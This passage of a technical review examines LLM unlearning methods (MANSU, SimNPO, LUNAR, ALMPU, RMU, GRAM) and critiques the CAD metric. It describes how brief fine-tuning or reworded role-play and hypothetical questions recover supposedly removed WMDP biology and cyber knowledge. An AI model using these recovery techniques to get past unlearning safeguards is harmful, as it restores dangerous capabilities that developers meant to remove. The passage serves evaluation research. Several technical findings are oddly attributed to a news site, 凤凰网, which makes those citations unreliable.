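SimNPO has the highest CAD, but Sadhu and colleagues attribute this to broad damage, because its forget-set accuracy of 0.250 came with a large shift outside the circuit and an MMLU score below 0.3. Elsewhere, the paper lists SimNPO's MMLU score on the same task as 0.553, which would mean much less damage. LUNAR, which trains one MLP matrix outside the circuit to redirect activations, has almost no CAD, and Sadhu and colleagues treat it as the prime example of hidden knowledge. Only MANSU has both a CAD above 1 and a small shift outside the circuit.

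### What a high CAD can mean

CAD favours MANSU because it measures change in the same MLPs that MANSU trains. The formula also doesn't distinguish increases from decreases. CAD would be 1 whether every score in the circuit doubled or fell to zero.

In a control experiment, Sadhu and colleagues trained the five lowest-ranked MLPs, which share no weights with the five highest-ranked. CAD was 0.511, about the same as for GA on all weights. This suggests that a method can produce a large CAD while leaving the circuit's weights alone, although they write that it cannot. This inference assumes that they measured CAD on the original circuit in both cases.

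This can happen because an edge's EAP-IG score is a difference in activations multiplied by a gradient. The activations depend on earlier layers and the gradient depends on later ones, so an edit anywhere can change the score. If a late layer reduced every edge's influence on the answer to a tenth of its original value, CAD would be 0.9 even though the circuit was intact. SimNPO seems to work in a similar way. According to 凤凰网, models unlearned with GA, NPO or SimNPO appear to compute the answer partway through their layers and suppress it near the output.

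High CAD also occurs when a model has lost little or no knowledge. MANSU lowered Qwen-3-8B's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions by only 4 points, yet CAD was 1.053. On the Harry Potter text, the original Qwen model scored 0.024, so there was almost no knowledge to remove. MANSU's version scored 0.021, with a CAD of 1.143. If a CAD above 1 means that the circuit is gone, the model must have answered the cybersecurity questions without it.

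Language models do seem to have such alternatives. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that models recall facts through several paths and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, it took between 44 and 273 neurons, as 凤凰网 reports. CAD adds up changes only over edges in the original circuit, so it would miss a path outside that circuit. Rerunning EAP-IG on all the edges of the unlearned model would be a better check, particularly for questions the model still answers correctly.

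The activation measure has problems too. For all five methods other than LUNAR and MANSU, the shift inside the circuit equals CAD to three decimal places on every dataset and both models, 40 matches in total. Sadhu and colleagues argue that the two coincide when a method changes the whole model, which doesn't explain the match for GA on three MLPs, since it changes only part of the model. Activations and attribution scores are also different quantities and should rarely agree so exactly. One column may be a copy of the other, which would leave the true CAD of these methods unknown. Sadhu and colleagues also propose the ratio of inside to outside shift as a measure of how localized a change is, but by that measure LUNAR (3.8) is more localized than MANSU (3.0).

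CAD was no better at predicting the effect of quantization. When GA was applied to all of Qwen's weights, CAD was 1.057 on the chemistry questions, but quantization raised accuracy by 5.7 points. With LUNAR, Llama's accuracy on the biology questions rose by only 1.7 points, despite a CAD of 0.041.

### Further training

A stronger test of the third claim is to train the unlearned model a little more and see whether the knowledge returns. Freezing parameters during unlearning doesn't prevent this, because anyone who has the weights can later train all of them. That training can restore the knowledge without reversing the unlearning update if the model learns another way to produce the answer.

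A test for leftover knowledge can itself teach the model that knowledge. Feng, Xu and colleagues show in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations introduce substantial new information, and that results vary considerably between tasks. Experimenters can reduce this risk by training the model on unrelated text, or by training it on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others that the first group doesn't help it guess.

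*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* summarizes experiments of the second kind by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger. Their datasets included historical dates, a filtered version of WMDP and the birthdays of invented people. No technique they tested removed a significant fraction of the information. 凤凰网 reports that retraining on some of the facts brought accuracy on the others back to 88% of its level before unlearning.

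*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes a test of restricted updates in which researchers trained birthdays into one set of layers, then used gradient ascent on other layers to unlearn them. Retraining recovered the information. In the planted-knowledge experiment by Lee and colleagues, training value vectors that did not hold the knowledge suppressed answers as effectively as training those that did. The birthday result suggests that such suppression can leave the facts recoverable.

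Evidence that targeting the right parameters works better is mixed. In LACUNA, the advantage held for email addresses but not for phone numbers. The fact-lookup edits of Guo and colleagues resisted relearning only about as well as training the entire model did.

According to Sadhu and colleagues, *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) also found that models which appear to have forgotten can recover their original behaviour after minimal fine-tuning. Sadhu and colleagues cite this as a reason to look beyond accuracy, but they do not fine-tune MANSU's models. There seems to be no published relearning test of MANSU.

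#### A localized method built to resist relearning

Tian and Zhou, in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, designed their method, ALMPU, for this test. It has two phases:

1. Attach trainable multipliers to the output of every attention head, freeze the model, and train the multipliers on the forget set with a penalty that keeps most of them small. Select the heads whose multipliers changed most.
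2. Alternate between two kinds of training. One updates the model with the RMU loss. The other trains small additions to the selected heads' outputs, which pull the model's forget-set predictions back towards the original's.

The additions simulate an attack, and unlearning is supposed to find a solution that withstands them. But as Tian and Zhou describe it, the RMU step runs without the additions, so they would not affect the weights. The code may apply them in both steps.

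They unlearned WMDP's biology material from Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned the model on samples of either the forget-set text or WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The table shows their scores converted to accuracy on the biology questions, on which the original model scored 64.6%.

| Method | After unlearning | 10 forget-set samples | 20 samples | 50 samples | 500 WikiText samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
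| GA | 27.9% | 60.8% | 61.7% | 63.6% | – |
| NPO | 30.0% | 53.0% | 60.0% | 64.0% | 60.2% |
| RMU | 29.1% | 48.4% | 61.8% | 63.9% | 31.5% |
| ALMPU | 29.9% | 33.3% | 45.4% | 57.8% | 31.9% |

ALMPU slowed recovery considerably, but after 50 samples the model had still regained about 80% of its lost accuracy. With the other three methods, it had regained nearly all of it. Fifty samples probably cannot teach enough biology to explain this recovery, so most of the knowledge must have remained.

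The WikiText result is the clearest evidence against NPO, since general articles should teach the model little about bioweapons. RMU and ALMPU barely changed in the same test. Restricted updates could explain the difference, since RMU's loss reaches only the earlier layers, but so could the methods' different losses. The retain set also included WikiText, so RMU and ALMPU had already trained the model to keep its activations on that text near their original values. Other unrelated text might have affected them more.

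Tian and Zhou's comparison of heads is relevant even though ALMPU's localization restricts where the additions act, not which weights change. After relearning on 50 forget-set samples, accuracy was 57.8% with the selected heads, 61.8% with a random quarter of the heads, and 56.9% with all of them. Using all the heads resisted relearning slightly better than using the selected heads, although that model had forgotten less to begin with (36.1% accuracy against 29.9%). Tian and Zhou do not state how many heads they selected, so it is unclear which random set is the fairest comparison. They also report no test of general ability.

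#### Distance from the original weights

Tian and Zhou attribute the fragility of methods such as NPO to small learning rates, which keep the weights near their old values, but they do not measure the weight changes. Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) measured them for image classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted* and found that an unlearned model's L2 distance from the original helped predict its resistance to relearning. Linear mode connectivity, meaning that the loss stays low along a straight line between the two sets of weights, also helped predict it.

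If the same holds for language models, MANSU should do well, because its update is more than 100 times the size of GA's. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, AdamW could reverse GA's typical change in one step but would need about 84 steps to reverse a change as large as MANSU's floor.

But it is easy to move a model further from its original weights without removing any knowledge. In the two-weight example, changing *b* to −0.4 would move the model much further while leaving the fact in *a*. Restricting updates to fewer weights also reduces the distance unless each weight changes more. Nobody appears to have compared restricted and full updates at equal distance in a relearning test.

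#### Making the location in advance

Deleting part of a model can remove knowledge durably if training has confined the knowledge to that part. Anthropic tested this with GRAM, which routes what a model learns about each dual-use subject to a separate module. Deleting a module removed the capability and resisted relearning about as well as filtering the data out of training, without lowering general performance. An unlearning technique applied after ordinary training only suppressed the knowledge, and a little fine-tuning restored it. The models had between 50 million and 5 billion parameters.

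GRAM doesn't require finding the knowledge, because training determines where it is stored. This isn't an option for models that have already been trained in the ordinary way. For these, *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) proposes restricting updates to certain directions instead of certain weights. The method identifies patterns in activations and gradients that many kinds of text share, and removes them before calculating the update, so that the update targets only what is specific to the unwanted facts.

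### Changed questions

Unlearned knowledge can sometimes be recovered without access to the weights. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty et al., 2026) tested whether different wording could bring back answers about TOFU's invented authors. Microsoft Research presented the study in a post on 30 November 2026 (Hughes, 2026, *Forgotten, or just hidden?*).

The researchers unlearned two authors from Llama-3.2-3B with NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, which rewards plausible alternative answers. A second language model then rewrote the 40 questions in eight styles, including role-play, hypothetical questions and multiple choice, and tried again when an attempt failed. A third model scored how much of the true answer each response revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a success.

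Several of the methods had a forget quality above 0.91 out of 1. Yet the rewritten questions revealed answers 72.8% to 84.3% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the original model. Plain translations into seven other languages revealed answers only 2.95% of the time.

The gap between the two kinds of test is large, but the success rates probably overstate how much knowledge remained. The threshold is low, repeated attempts give a model more chances to guess, and a multiple-choice question contains the right answer. A retrained model would also succeed sometimes, so its score would be a better baseline than the original model's. When Gupta and colleagues checked ten responses by hand, they agreed with the automatic verdict on seven.

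Of the four methods, only RMU has a loss that leaves later layers unchanged, and its success rate was still at least 72.8%. FOM-UL resisted jailbreaks better than GA applied to all weights, but it also uses a different loss, so the advantage may not come from training fewer layers.
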